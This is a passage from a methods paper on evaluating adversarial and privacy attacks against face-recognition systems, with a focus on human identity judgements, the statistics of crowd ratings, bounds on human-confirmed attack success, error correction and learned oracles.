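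Similarity rankings only compare methods with each other, so they do not show whether any method kept the person recognisable. In *3D FaceShell* (2026), 13 participants ranked the outputs of four methods by how well they preserved identity, and the paper's own method had the best average rank, 1.61. The four average ranks must add up to 10 however good or bad the images are, so the method could have ranked first just by changing the face less than the others did.

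### What recent papers measure

Many recent papers on attacks and privacy tools use scores that, like pixel norms, don't measure perceived identity, meaning whose face people see. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026), which edits facial expressions to protect photographs, reports the share of faces that a recognition system misclassifies, along with PSNR and SSIM, two standard measures of how closely one image matches another. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) uses SSIM and perceptual hashes, short codes that change when a picture looks different.

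*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) counts protection as successful in a verification test if the image's identity changes. It uses recognition models to check for that change, so "identity" here means the models' output.

Other papers do consult people but ask them about something else:

- *AuraMask* (2026) used a power analysis to choose 315 participants for each of two rounds. They saw an original photograph beside a filtered one and completed an eight-item scale that doesn't measure identity.
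- *FLUID* (2025) had users guess whether a generative model had de-identified a face. They picked out 38% of FLUID's images, which suggests that the faces look natural but not that the original people are unrecognisable.
- *No Way To Steal My Face* (2026) tries to stop image generators from reproducing a person's face. People favoured its results over those of other methods in 92% of responses, but that comparison doesn't show whether the person was still recognisable.

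*How Private is Private?* (2026) has raters judge identity. They see an original and a de-identified face, tick which of four attributes still match, and then answer "same person", "different people" or "unsure". Ticking attributes first may lead raters to compare features one by one instead of judging the whole face. The researchers fixed three validity checks before collecting data. One requires raters to call identical pairs the same person, which would catch some random clicking but not a rater who always answered "same person".

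### What 76.6% "same" leaves open

Kakizaki and Yoshida (2019), in *Adversarial Image Translation*, also asked about identity. Their generative attack changes a person's hair colour or adds make-up or eyeglasses, while pushing a recognition network towards a chosen target. It succeeded about 90% of the time when the attacker had full access to the network. Kakizaki and Yoshida showed Mechanical Turk workers 100 original images, each paired with its edited version, and asked "Do the two images have the same personal identity?" Five workers judged each pair, and 383 of the 500 answers (76.6%) were "same". They conclude that the edits keep the person identifiable.

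The study reports no foil pairs, which are pairs of different people included to show how readily observers answer "same". If we treat 76.6% as the hit rate H, the sensitivity d′ depends only on the missing false alarm rate F. It is z(0.766) − z(0.20) = 0.73 + 0.84 = 1.57 if F is 20%, and 0.73 − 0.25, or about 0.47, if F is 60%. The last column below gives the matching AUC as a percentage.

| Foil pairs called "same" | d′ | Edited pair looks more alike |
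|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.37 | 95% |
| 20% | 1.57 | 87% |
| 40% | 0.98 | 76% |
| 60% | 0.47 | 63% |
| 76.6% | 0 | 50% |

High foil rates do occur. In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2021), 66 workers judged whether pairs of faces showed the same person. They answered "same" for 50.3% of real mated pairs and 52.2% of real non-mated pairs (the foils), a d′ of about −0.05. They also answered "same" for 49.1% and 50.7% of pairs that matched a real face with a synthetic one partly derived from it. The results for the real pairs show that the workers' answers carried almost no information about identity. Without those pairs, a researcher might have concluded that about half of the synthetic faces reveal a person they came from.

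Shen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar faces were too hard to match. But all the mated pairs were frontal portraits, and untrained people average 89.9% on the Glasgow test, which also uses good photographs. Careless answers seem a more likely explanation, particularly since the paper doesn't describe any attention checks.

The second omission in Kakizaki and Yoshida's study is an unedited baseline, without which we can't tell how many of the 117 "different" answers the attack caused. Some people may answer "different" whenever the hair colour changes. Kakizaki and Yoshida already had suitable comparison images, because they had made the same hair, make-up and eyeglass edits without the adversarial part. Those edits alone lowered one network's accuracy from 97% to 85% and another's from 95% to 73%. Showing these images to the workers would have separated the effect of the cosmetic edits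 from the effect of the attack.

Finally, this was an impersonation attack, but the workers never compared the edited faces with the targets, so the study would have missed faces that resembled both people.

Adding the target also provides foils. The evaluator can show some workers the target's photograph with the source person's unedited photograph, and show others the target's photograph with the edited one. If "same" answers rise from 10% for the unedited photograph to 30% for the edited one, the edit has made the face look more like the target. If they stay at 10%, the system has probably responded to something that people ignore.

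### Choosing the photographs to compare

Kakizaki and Yoshida paired each edited face with its own source image. The two images usually share a pose, expression, background and lighting, so workers can match them without paying much attention to the faces. But the pairing also makes every small change easy to spot, and some workers may answer "different" whenever they see one.

Foils are hard to construct for this kind of comparison. Two ordinary photographs of different people have different backgrounds, so workers could reject them without looking at the faces. This would make the false alarm rate misleadingly low and inflate d′. Unedited pairs are no better as a baseline, since each would be two copies of the same photograph.

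Comparing the edited face with a different photograph of the source person avoids these problems and matches the definition of a dodging example, in which the oracle judges the edited image x′ against the enrolled image r. People reject some mated pairs even without an attack, so the evaluator also needs their answers for the unedited image x paired with the same r. If they call 80% of the unedited pairs and 70% of the edited pairs "same", the edit has lowered the rate by ten percentage points.

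Comparing an edited face with its source image x can help show why the face fails, but it shouldn't be the only comparison. If people reject the edited face against r but accept it against x, the difference between the two original photographs may explain the rejection more than the edit does.

Comparing successive steps of an edit can hide a large total change. In *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023), 27 participants judged whether neighbouring images in a range of edits from −0.2 to 0.2, such as −0.2 and −0.1, showed the same person. Three people saw each pair, and two "yes" answers were enough to count the identity as preserved. But people could accept all four steps and still say that the images at −0.2 and 0.2 show different people. If one person's face were changed into another's in a hundred steps, they would probably accept every neighbouring pair.

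The evaluator also has to decide how much of each photograph to show. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) presents a privacy tool that changes the face slightly and leaves the rest of the photograph alone. The paper argues that friends recognise people in shared photographs partly by their hair, clothes and build. Showing friends the whole photograph is therefore a fair test of whether such a tool serves its purpose, but a poor test of whether the face itself still shows the same person, because friends might recognise the person by their clothes.

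### Yes-or-no answers and graded answers

A yes-or-no question is simple, but unlike a graded scale, it doesn't distinguish a guess from a firm opinion. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (2022) describes an earlier comparison of people with algorithms in which participants chose from five options, including "do not know". Ratings like these let an evaluator calculate an AUC or see how the result changes with a stricter cutoff.

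To turn ratings into labels, the evaluator needs a rule for answers in the middle of the scale, such as "unsure". Suppose 60 of 100 answers about an edited face are "same", 20 are "unsure" and 20 are "different". The "same" rate is 60% if "unsure" counts as "different", 75% if the evaluator drops the "unsure" answers, and 80% if "unsure" counts as "same". Choosing the rule before seeing the data prevents the evaluator from picking whichever figure makes the attack look most successful.

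### How many people should judge each pair

An average over all answers doesn't show how many pairs people confirmed. In Kakizaki and Yoshida's study, 383 "same" answers spread over 100 pairs could give a majority for "same" on as few as 61 pairs or on all 100. The number of pairs with five "same" answers could be anything from 0 to 76. Counting the attacks that fool the system but not people requires the answers for each pair, but the paper gives only the average.

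A majority vote depends on who is on the panel, so a different panel might reach a different result. If 70% of all potential workers would call a certain pair "same", a panel of three independently chosen workers would return a majority for "same" only 78% of the time.

| Workers per pair | 60% would say "same" | 70% would say "same" | 90% would say "same" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 78% | 97% |
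| 5 | 68% | 84% | 99% |
| 9 | 73% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 75% | 92% | 99.97% |

Three workers per pair are enough for a stable label when nearly everybody agrees. When workers are almost evenly split, even eleven give an unstable label, so it makes more sense to report the pair as uncertain than to add more workers. Workers often disagree even on easier questions. In the study by Song and colleagues, all five workers agreed on the apparent gender of only about 55% of the generated faces.

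### Why 500 answers are fewer than 500 observations

Kakizaki and Yoshida's 500 answers concern only 100 pairs. If one pair contains a badly distorted face, all five workers are likely to answer "different", and the fifth answer adds little to the first four. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers about the same pair are no more alike than answers about different pairs, and 1 if everyone always agrees about a pair. With m answers per pair, the design effect is

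D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by D gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. The paper doesn't report ρ, so the table below shows several possible values.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval around 76.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 72.9% to 80.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 278 | 71.6% to 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 167 | 70.2% to 83.0% |
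| 1 | 5.0 | 100 | 68.3% to 84.9% |

Answers from the same worker are also correlated, because a lenient worker says "same" more often. Suppose that 20 workers each judged 25 pairs, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers from one worker and 0.2 between answers about one pair. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.2 + 24 × 0.1 = 4.2, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 119 independent answers. Kakizaki and Yoshida don't say how many workers took part. Fazlija and colleagues handle both sources of correlation with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for differences between raters and between images.

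Spreading a fixed number of answers over more pairs gives a more precise estimate of the overall rate. With ρ = 0.5, 500 answers give the same precision as 167 independent answers if five people judge each of 100 pairs, but 333 if two people judge each of 250 pairs. However, two people are too few to label an individual pair reliably, so the evaluator has to choose between estimating how often people see the same person and labelling each attacked pair.

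Taking a majority vote on each image doesn't make up for having too few images. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues collected 1,100 answers per attack, but their accuracy figures come from 100 majority labels. Accuracy for the Bandits attack was 54%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 64%. That interval includes the 60% for another attack, NES, at the same setting, so the study can't reliably show which of the two is harder to notice.

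An equivalence test for identity preservation needs still more data. Suppose that people call 85% of unedited pairs "same", and the evaluator wants to show that editing lowers this by less than ten percentage points. If the edit truly has no effect, the number of independent answers needed for an 80% chance of passing a test at the 5% level is

n = 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 219

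for each kind of pair. With five answers per pair and ρ = 0.5, that becomes about 656 answers from 132 edited pairs, and as many from unedited ones. Nine answers per pair would reduce the number of pairs only to 122. For a margin of five points, the required numbers are four times as large. These figures ignore the correlation within each worker's answers, so a real study would need more.

### Careless answers and unrepresentative workers

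Workers who click at random answer "same" about half the time, which makes an edit look more harmful than it is if people would otherwise recognise the face, and less harmful if they wouldn't. Suppose attentive workers answer "same" for 85% of mated pairs and 15% of foils, which gives a d′ of 2.07. If 30% of workers guess, the rates become 74.5% and 25.5%, and d′ falls to 1.32.

In the first SCOOTER experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people and kept the data of only 74. Seventeen failed a colour vision test, although all had declared that they weren't colour-blind, and many of the wrong answers looked careless. Another 16 failed a check that they understood the task, and 16 left or had technical problems. The other five failed at least two of six attention checks, half of which used obviously altered images and half of which contained a written instruction to choose a particular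 answer.

An identity study needs some easy pairs that show the same person and some that show different people. Workers who always answer "different" will fail on two nearly identical photographs, and workers who always answer "same" will fail on a young woman paired with an old man. The evaluator should exclude workers only for failing these pairs. Excluding those who disagree with the majority about edited faces would remove the disagreement the study is supposed to measure.

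Some normal variation will remain after these checks. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants rated 25 original images and 75 attacked ones for conspicuous changes and image quality. Even the originals were rated 4 or 5 7.4% of the time, and those ratings seem to mean a noticeable problem.

Evaluators should report who the workers were, including details that affect face matching. *Face-Off* (2020) gives the sex, age, education and privacy preferences of 423 workers across three studies, 60% to 75% of them men. Its table omits race, which matters more for an identity question because of the other-race effect. Fazlija and colleagues report that South Africans were overrepresented among their participants, whose median age was 29. The makeup of the sample could matter a great deal for faces, even if it matters little for recoloured photographs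 of objects.

### Human labels for faces without a recorded identity

In the studies so far, each edited face came from a photograph with a recorded identity or at least from a known source image. In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan used human answers as the identity labels for entirely synthetic faces. They generated 600 faces of different apparent races and genders, then varied each one's pose, lighting, age and expression. This produced 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender.

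Nine annotators judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" (0) to "likely different" (1), in steps of 0.25. Liang and colleagues dropped the two highest and two lowest scores, averaged the other five, and labelled the pair as mated if the average was at most 0.3. Dropping the extremes limits the influence of one or two careless annotators, even if nobody identifies them.

The cutoff has a large effect on uncertain pairs. If four of the middle five answers are "possibly same" and one is "not sure", the average is 0.30 and the pair counts as mated. If one of those four annotators answers "not sure" instead, the average rises to 0.35 and the pair counts as non-mated. Accepting this second pair would then count as a false match, although no annotator in the middle five thought that the faces were different. Liang and colleagues repeated their analysis with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.4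 and found the same broad trends between demographic groups, but the label of an individual pair can still change with the cutoff.

They describe the annotators as consistent because the median standard deviation of the scores for a pair was about 0.3. But this is weak agreement, since nine people choosing among the five options at random would produce about 0.35. Averaging nine such scores helps, because the standard error of the mean is about 0.1. For pairs with an average near 0.3, however, the label would still often depend on which nine people rated them.

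The pairs of different faces serve as foils, and the annotators generally agreed with the intended identities. Where they disagreed, either the generator had changed the person by mistake or the annotators had misjudged the faces. Liang and colleagues can't tell which because they didn't show the same annotators photographs of real people. That comparison, which they suggest for future work, would supply the missing hit and false alarm rates.

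To keep irrelevant details from influencing the judgements, they also replaced everything outside the head with white and removed images that annotators found obviously fake. Hair remained visible, so people may have matched some faces by their nearly identical hairstyles.

### A minimal protocol

The following protocol would avoid the main problems in these studies:

1. Ask whether the two images show the same person. Workers can notice 97% of an attack's alterations without giving any information about identity.
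2. Compare the edited face with a different photograph of the source person, ideally the one that the system uses. A comparison with the source image lets workers match backgrounds and poses.
3. For an impersonation attack, also compare the edited face with the target. Kakizaki and Yoshida's 76.6% can't rule out that observers would have accepted both identities.
4. Include unedited mated pairs and foil pairs in the same session, with similar framing and image quality. Shen and colleagues' workers answered "same" about half the time for every kind of pair, and the SCOOTER ratings of unaltered images changed with the images around them.
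5. Use a graded scale with an "unsure" option, and fix the cutoff in advance. In Liang and colleagues' rule, one more unsure annotator can turn a mated pair into a non-mated one.
6. Collect about nine answers per pair if each pair needs its own label, and report closely divided pairs as uncertain. With three workers, a pair that 70% of people would call "same" gets the opposite label about one time in five.
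7. Choose the number of pairs from the precision required, allowing for correlated answers. Under plausible assumptions, Kakizaki and Yoshida's 500 answers are worth only 119 independent ones.
8. Add easy pairs that catch both constant "same" and constant "different" answers. Identical photographs alone would miss the first.
9. Record the workers' race, age and country, and whether they know the faces. The *Face-Off* table leaves out race, so readers can't check for an own-group effect.
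10. Publish every answer with anonymous worker and pair numbers. The average in Kakizaki and Yoshida's study is compatible with a majority for "same" on anywhere from 61 to 100 pairs.

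## Attack success when people are unsure of the label

The attack success rate counts every wrong answer from the system, including answers that most people would also give. Human-confirmed attack success (HCS) counts only the attacked pairs that the system gets wrong and people get right. For a dodging attack on N mated pairs, it is

HCS = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(xᵢ′, rᵢ)] · pᵢ

C is the system's answer for the altered image xᵢ′ and the enrolled image rᵢ, where 1 means "same person", and pᵢ is the share of observers who answer "same". If the system rejects a pair that seven out of ten observers accept, the pair adds 0.7 to the sum. An evaluator who wants a single label per pair can take a majority vote instead, in which case this pair adds 1.

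The calculation needs the system's answer and people's answers for the same images. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira and colleagues tested seven recognition networks and 181 people on images from two attacks, but they report the two sets of results as separate averages. Those averages give a range for the human-confirmed rate but not its exact value.

### BoundStyle and DiffPrivate

BoundStyle is the StyleGAN3 attack in *STYLEAT*. Let l be the internal code of a photograph, G the generator, r the person's enrolled image, and F the steps that crop a face and compute its embedding. The attack looks for a shift δ that minimises

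sim( F(G(l + δ)), F(r) ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

The attack starts from a random shift and takes 30 gradient steps, scaling the shift back whenever its length exceeds β. Shapira and colleagues found the five main directions of the shifts at β = 3. One ages the face, thins the hair and adds a beard. Another changes the lighting and the shape of the nose. The other three make the face look younger, turn the head, and change the width of the face. The inherited label is doubtful for the edits that reshape the nose or widen the face.

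Le and Carlsson (2025) describe *DiffPrivate*, which began as a privacy tool. One version reconstructs a photograph with the image generator Stable Diffusion, then adjusts the generator's internal representation of the photograph until a recognition network no longer matches the face. A mask confines the changes to the face, and a penalty preserves the picture's structure. Le and Carlsson want people to still recognise the person, but they measure visual quality with LPIPS, which compares two images using a network's internal features, and did not ask people whose face they saw.

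Shapira and colleagues added a cap on the length of DiffPrivate's shift, ‖Δz‖, and set it at values from 1 to 6. The two methods' budgets measure distance in different spaces, so a budget of 3 for BoundStyle isn't half of a budget of 6 for DiffPrivate.

### People and networks under attack

The seven networks had to match 216 mated pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, a collection of celebrity photographs. Three of them (MobileFace, ArcFace and MagFace) share an architecture but differ in training, so an average over all seven gives that architecture extra weight.

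Each of the 181 participants in the user study judged 30 pairs, 20 mated and 10 non-mated, as "same" or "different". One photograph in each mated pair was unaltered, and the other was either unaltered or attacked. The study therefore had non-mated pairs and an unedited baseline, both of which Kakizaki and Yoshida's study lacked. The table shows the share of mated pairs matched correctly. The network columns average the seven published accuracies.

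| Attack | Budget | People | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| BoundStyle | 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| BoundStyle | 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 69.8% | 98.5% | 66.5% |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 67.2% | 94.6% | 51.3% |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 54.9% | 73.5% | 31.8% |
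| DiffPrivate | 5 | 54.5% | 43.7% | 21.7% |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 47.0% | 35.4% | 16.3% |

Under BoundStyle, people did worse than the networks at every budget. The smallest edit lowered people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 6 points for the networks on LFW and 18 on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues still call people's accuracy at the lowest budgets high, since participants kept 76% to 82% of their accuracy on clean pairs.

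At β = 3, the networks rejected 54% of the LFW pairs and people rejected 67% of the pairs they saw. The networks could have accepted every pair that people recognised, so these averages neither show nor rule out a weakness specific to machines.

At DiffPrivate's highest budget, by contrast, people accepted 47% of the pairs, while the networks accepted only 16% on VGG-Face. Even if people accepted every pair that the networks did, about 31% of all pairs would still be accepted by people but rejected by the networks.

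The evidence that DiffPrivate relies partly on invisible pixel noise supports the same conclusion. Its changes contained considerably more fine detail than BoundStyle's, and a filter that the attacker didn't know about raised the RepVGG network's accuracy on DiffPrivate's images from 38.0% to 69.9% at the highest budget on LFW. People are unlikely to be misled by noise they can't see, so an attack that relies partly on it should fool networks more often than people. BoundStyle's images also fool other networks more readily than DiffPrivate's do, which is consistent with BoundStyle making visible changes to the face.

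### Bounds from two separate averages

Suppose a system rejects six of ten attacked pairs and accepts four, and people recognise five of the ten. At most four of those five can be among the accepted pairs, so the system must have rejected between one and five of the pairs that people recognised.

In general, let e be the share of pairs the system gets wrong and h the share people get right. Then

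max(0, e + h − 1) ≤ HCS ≤ min(e, h)

Since 1 − e is the system's accuracy, the lower bound is people's accuracy minus the system's, or zero if that difference is negative. The next table applies the formula to the averages above.

| Attack | Budget | HCS, LFW | HCS, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 1 | 0 to 7% | 0 to 19% |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 0 to 14% | 0 to 27% |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 0 to 26% | 0 to 40% |
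| BoundStyle | 3 | 0 to 33% | 0 to 33% |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 0 to 2% | 3 to 33% |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 0 to 5% | 16 to 49% |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 0 to 26% | 23 to 55% |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 11 to 55% | 33 to 55% |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 12 to 47% | 31 to 47% |

A larger budget can raise the attack success rate while lowering the upper bound on the success rate that people could confirm. On VGG-Face, increasing the budget β from 2 to 3 raises BoundStyle's success rate from 40% to 63%, but lowers the upper bound from 40% to 33% because people recognise fewer of the faces.

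The DiffPrivate result on VGG-Face remains after allowing for sampling error. At the highest budget, the 95% interval for people's accuracy runs from 41.1% to 53.0%, and the interval for SwinT, the most accurate network there, runs from 13.6% to 25.8%. Subtracting the top of SwinT's interval from the bottom of the interval for people still leaves a lower bound of 15%. The result on LFW is much weaker. SwinT got 49.1% of those pairs right, slightly more than people did, so its lower bound is zero.

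The true HCS depends on whether people and networks fail on the same images. If their mistakes were independent, HCS would be e × h, which at the highest budgets on VGG-Face is 21% for BoundStyle and 39% for DiffPrivate. The real figures are probably lower, particularly for BoundStyle, because an edit that changes a face a lot should make both people and networks more likely to reject it.

These bounds apply to the average over individual answers and barely constrain the result of a majority vote. If every DiffPrivate pair at the highest budget drew 47% "same" answers, no pair would have a majority for "same". If the answers were distributed differently, up to about 94% of the pairs could have a bare majority for "same".

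### Correcting for ordinary human error

People reject about 15% of mated pairs even without an attack, so some of their "different" answers about edited faces are not caused by the edit. Epidemiologists have the same problem when a medical test misses some ill people and wrongly flags some healthy ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard correction.

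Let π be the share of edited pairs that really still show the source person, and q the share that observers call "same". Sensitivity is the probability that observers answer "same" when the identity has survived, and specificity is the probability that they answer "different" when it hasn't. The "same" answers come from both kinds of pair:

q = sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

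π = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction assumes that each pair has a right answer independent of what these observers said, perhaps the answer that people who know the person well would give. If an evaluator treats the strangers' own answers as the oracle, there is nothing to correct and q is the final figure.

Assume that sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the approximate accuracy on clean pairs. For BoundStyle at β = 3,

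π = (0.332 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.26

The corrected share is lower than the 33.2% that people accepted. When the error rates are equal, errors move every result towards 50%, so the correction moves results away from 50%. At β = 1, it raises 64.8% to 71.1%. At DiffPrivate's highest budget, it only lowers 47.0% to 45.7%. If these assumptions hold, ordinary human error can't explain the low accuracy at β = 3.

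The corrected shares can replace h in the bounds. DiffPrivate on VGG-Face then has 29% to 46% confirmed success at its highest budget. BoundStyle's lower bound stays at zero at every budget because even the corrected share is below the networks' average accuracy. At β = 3 on LFW, the networks accept 45.8% of pairs but only 26% still show the person, so at least 20% of all pairs would count towards robust accuracy even though the identity had been lost.

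Dividing by 0.7 also widens the uncertainty. BoundStyle's 33.2% has an interval of 27.5% to 39.3% before the correction and 17.9% to 34.7% after it. The uncertainty is greater still if the error rates are estimated from a small sample. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people. Shapira and colleagues' participants gave 1,810 answers about non-mated pairs, so sampling error in the specificity should be small.

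### When clean-pair error rates don't apply

Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must also hold for the cases being corrected. Both rates could be lower for edited faces than for clean pairs, which would push the estimate in opposite directions.

Sensitivity falls if an edit makes a face harder to match without changing whose it is. Carragher and Hancock (2020), in *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, showed 138 people pairs of photographs with masks superimposed on neither face, one face or both. The underlying photographs were the same in all three conditions. Masks made people less able to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. They also changed people's criterion, so that people tended to judge unfamiliar masked faces as mismatches and familiar ones as matches.

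A second experiment shows how badly the correction can go wrong. In *Masked and elusive*, Sagana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 229 people to match low-quality crime videos to photographs. Converting the published d′ and c into rates gives a hit rate of about 78% when both faces were uncovered and 49% when only the eyes were visible in both. The false alarm rate hardly changed, at 38% and 36%. These figures are rough because each person judged only four pairs.

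Correcting the 49% with the rates for uncovered faces would give (0.486 − 0.380) / (0.784 − 0.380), or about 26%, as the share of covered pairs that showed the same person, when in fact all of them did. BoundStyle's corrected share at β = 3 is also 26%, so that figure doesn't establish that the edits changed three quarters of the identities. The edits may instead have made many of the faces harder to match.

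Specificity could fall because a face edited until it is no longer Anna's still resembles hers more than a random stranger's does. Edakoth and colleagues found that people accept close lookalikes more often than other non-mated pairs. If the 10 non-mated pairs in the *STYLEAT* study were random, results on them would overstate how well people reject a face that an edit has turned into someone similar.

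One response is to use ranges of error rates that depend on difficulty, as *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) does for detecting faults from machine vibrations. Its reviewers had a false positive rate of 57.9% on a test of the hardest cases. The paper assumes 5% to 10% for groups of clear recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many difficult ones. The table below similarly varies the assumptions for each attack at its highest budget.

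| Sensitivity | Specificity | Identity preserved, BoundStyle | Identity preserved, DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 26% | 46% |
| 70% | 85% | 33% | 58% |
| 85% | 95% | 35% | 53% |
| 85% | 70% | 6% | 31% |
| 70% | 95% | 43% | 65% |

DiffPrivate's lower bound on VGG-Face is at least 15% in every row. BoundStyle's lower bound is positive only on VGG-Face in the last row, where it is 6%. The contrast between the attacks therefore holds across a fairly wide range of human error, but the share of identities that either attack preserves is very uncertain.

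### Are the highest budgets only stress tests?

Shapira and colleagues describe the highest budgets as stress tests of worst-case vulnerability, not realistic deployment scenarios. They cite the drop in people's accuracy as a reason for not using larger edits.

This is a fair reason to report the results, but it doesn't establish what they measure. A network is correct to reject a face that no longer shows the enrolled person, however extreme the test. At β = 1, where people still accept about two thirds of the pairs, BoundStyle's success rate is only 7% on LFW and 19% on VGG-Face.

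*STYLEAT*'s defence also uses the highest budget, β = 3, in training. It retrains a network on BoundStyle images made with three attack steps instead of 30, and each image keeps the source person's label. Some of these images may no longer show that person, though fewer steps could mean milder edits. Under the full attack at β = 3, the retrained ResNet accepts 50.7% of LFW pairs, up from 39.5%, while people accept 33.2%. Shapira and colleagues count the increase as an improvement. Some of it could instead come from matching faces that people would say belong to someone else. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of excessive invariance in defended digit classifiers.

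### Limits of the comparison

Participants saw images from both datasets in one pool, so the bounds for each dataset use the pooled human accuracy, although people may have found one dataset harder. If the pool reflected the number of pairs in each dataset, people would have had to get about 16% right on VGG-Face and 69% right on LFW for DiffPrivate's lower bound on VGG-Face to fall to zero, which seems unlikely. Pooling the networks' results in the same proportions gives an accuracy of 27.4%, so at least 19.6% of all the pairs must be confirmed successes, however much people's accuracy differed between the datasets.

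The participants were a convenience sample, recruited because they were easy to reach, so their accuracy and their readiness to answer "same" may differ from the public's. The published intervals are about as wide as 230 to 310 independent answers would give, which is probably close to the number of answers at each budget. The intervals therefore seem to make little allowance for correlation between answers from the same person or about the same pair, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

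Most of the faces were presumably unfamiliar to participants, although both datasets contain many public figures whom some would know. Familiarity matters most for DiffPrivate's original purpose, because Le and Carlsson's users want to stay recognisable to people who know them. Participants accepted 47% of the pairs at the highest budget, but friends might do much better.

People and networks also applied different standards for accepting a match. Shapira and colleagues set the networks' thresholds for a 1% false match rate on clean LFW images, while an 85% specificity would mean that people accepted 15% of non-mated pairs. Some of DiffPrivate's confirmed successes could therefore disappear under a looser network threshold. With BoundStyle, by contrast, the networks accepted more of the edited pairs than people did, despite their stricter standard.

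### Matching each answer to its image

With image-level data, an evaluator could replace the bounds with an estimate. For each attacked image, the evaluator needs every participant's answer, the network the image was made against, and that network's similarity score. The network matters because BoundStyle and DiffPrivate produce a different edited image for each network, and Shapira and colleagues don't specify which network's images the participants saw. Publishing scores instead of decisions would let others repeat the calculation at a different threshold.

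The existing study may already contain enough answers to estimate HCS. The researchers could score each answer about an attacked pair as 1 if the participant said "same" and the network rejected that image, and as 0 otherwise, then average the scores at each budget. With about 250 independent answers, the estimate's margin of error would be at most about six percentage points, whereas BoundStyle's current bounds at β = 3 are 33 points apart.

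Image-level data would also improve the correction for human error. Edwards and colleagues describe applying this correction separately to groups with different error rates. An evaluator could correct people's answers separately for the pairs the network rejected and accepted, then multiply the corrected share among the rejected pairs by the attack success rate. The evaluator would still need to know people's sensitivity and specificity on edited faces. Observers who know the people pictured could help estimate these by judging a sample of the images that strangers had labelled.

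## A trained model as the oracle

Having people judge every attacked image soon takes a lot of work. Shapira and colleagues attacked 372 pairs of photographs at ten attack settings on each of seven networks, which makes about 26,000 edited images. If nine people each spent 12 seconds judging every image, the work would take about 780 hours. BoundStyle produces an image in about eight seconds on one graphics processor, so even one 12-second judgement would take longer than the attack.

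Some methods also need the oracle's output while they are running. BoundStyle takes 30 gradient steps per image, and an attacker who wanted to preserve identity would have to know at each step how the next small change would affect identity. A trained model can supply that gradient and people can't, so evaluators often use a learned oracle, a model whose output replaces the human answer.

### How evaluators build learned oracles

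Song and colleagues, who generated adversarial digits from scratch, put an oracle inside the attack. Their image generator came with an auxiliary classifier c, which they trained to name the digit in an image. Suppose the image should show the digit s while the classifier under attack, f, reads it as t. Writing g(z) for the image that the generator makes of s from an internal code z, the attack looks for the z that minimises

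L = −log f(t | g(z)) + λ₁ · D(z, z₀) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z))

The first term rewards images that f classifies as t. D keeps z near a random starting point z₀ so that repeated searches don't all end at the same image. The last term, the oracle, rewards images that c still classifies as s. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms.

The method works only if the oracle, c, tends to be right where the attacked classifier, f, is wrong. Song and colleagues hypothesise that the two classifiers are "relatively uncorrelated", although their training sets overlap. The search selects images on which c and f disagree, and the disagreement can result from a mistake by c as readily as from a mistake by f. Crowd workers rejected the intended digit in 11% to 13% of the images that fooled f.

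For faces, the usual oracle is a recognition network that the attack does not use, most often ArcFace, with a cut-off on its similarity score. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, describe a version that their company, Phota Labs, uses to test image generators. They average the embeddings of a person's enrolled photographs and rescale the average to length one. They then compare each generated face with this average and report the share of faces that reach the cut-off, for a range of cut-offs. They warn that embedding similarity need not match the likeness people perceive.

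Averaging changes the scale of the scores. If any two photographs of a person have a cosine similarity of ρ, a new photograph scores

ρ / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

against the average of n others. With ρ = 0.5 and ten enrolled photographs, the score is 0.67 instead of 0.5. A cut-off that suits comparisons between single photographs therefore doesn't suit comparisons with an average.

Even for single photographs, there is no agreed cut-off. *LAFR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on restoring degraded photographs of faces, calls 0.6 the standard threshold for ArcFace, whereas the early RobFR benchmark used a threshold equivalent to 0.284. Differences between versions of ArcFace may partly explain the gap, as may the fact that a restored photograph should resemble its own original more than a different picture of the person. But an evaluator who applied 0.6 to pairs of different photographs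 could easily reject many unedited faces.

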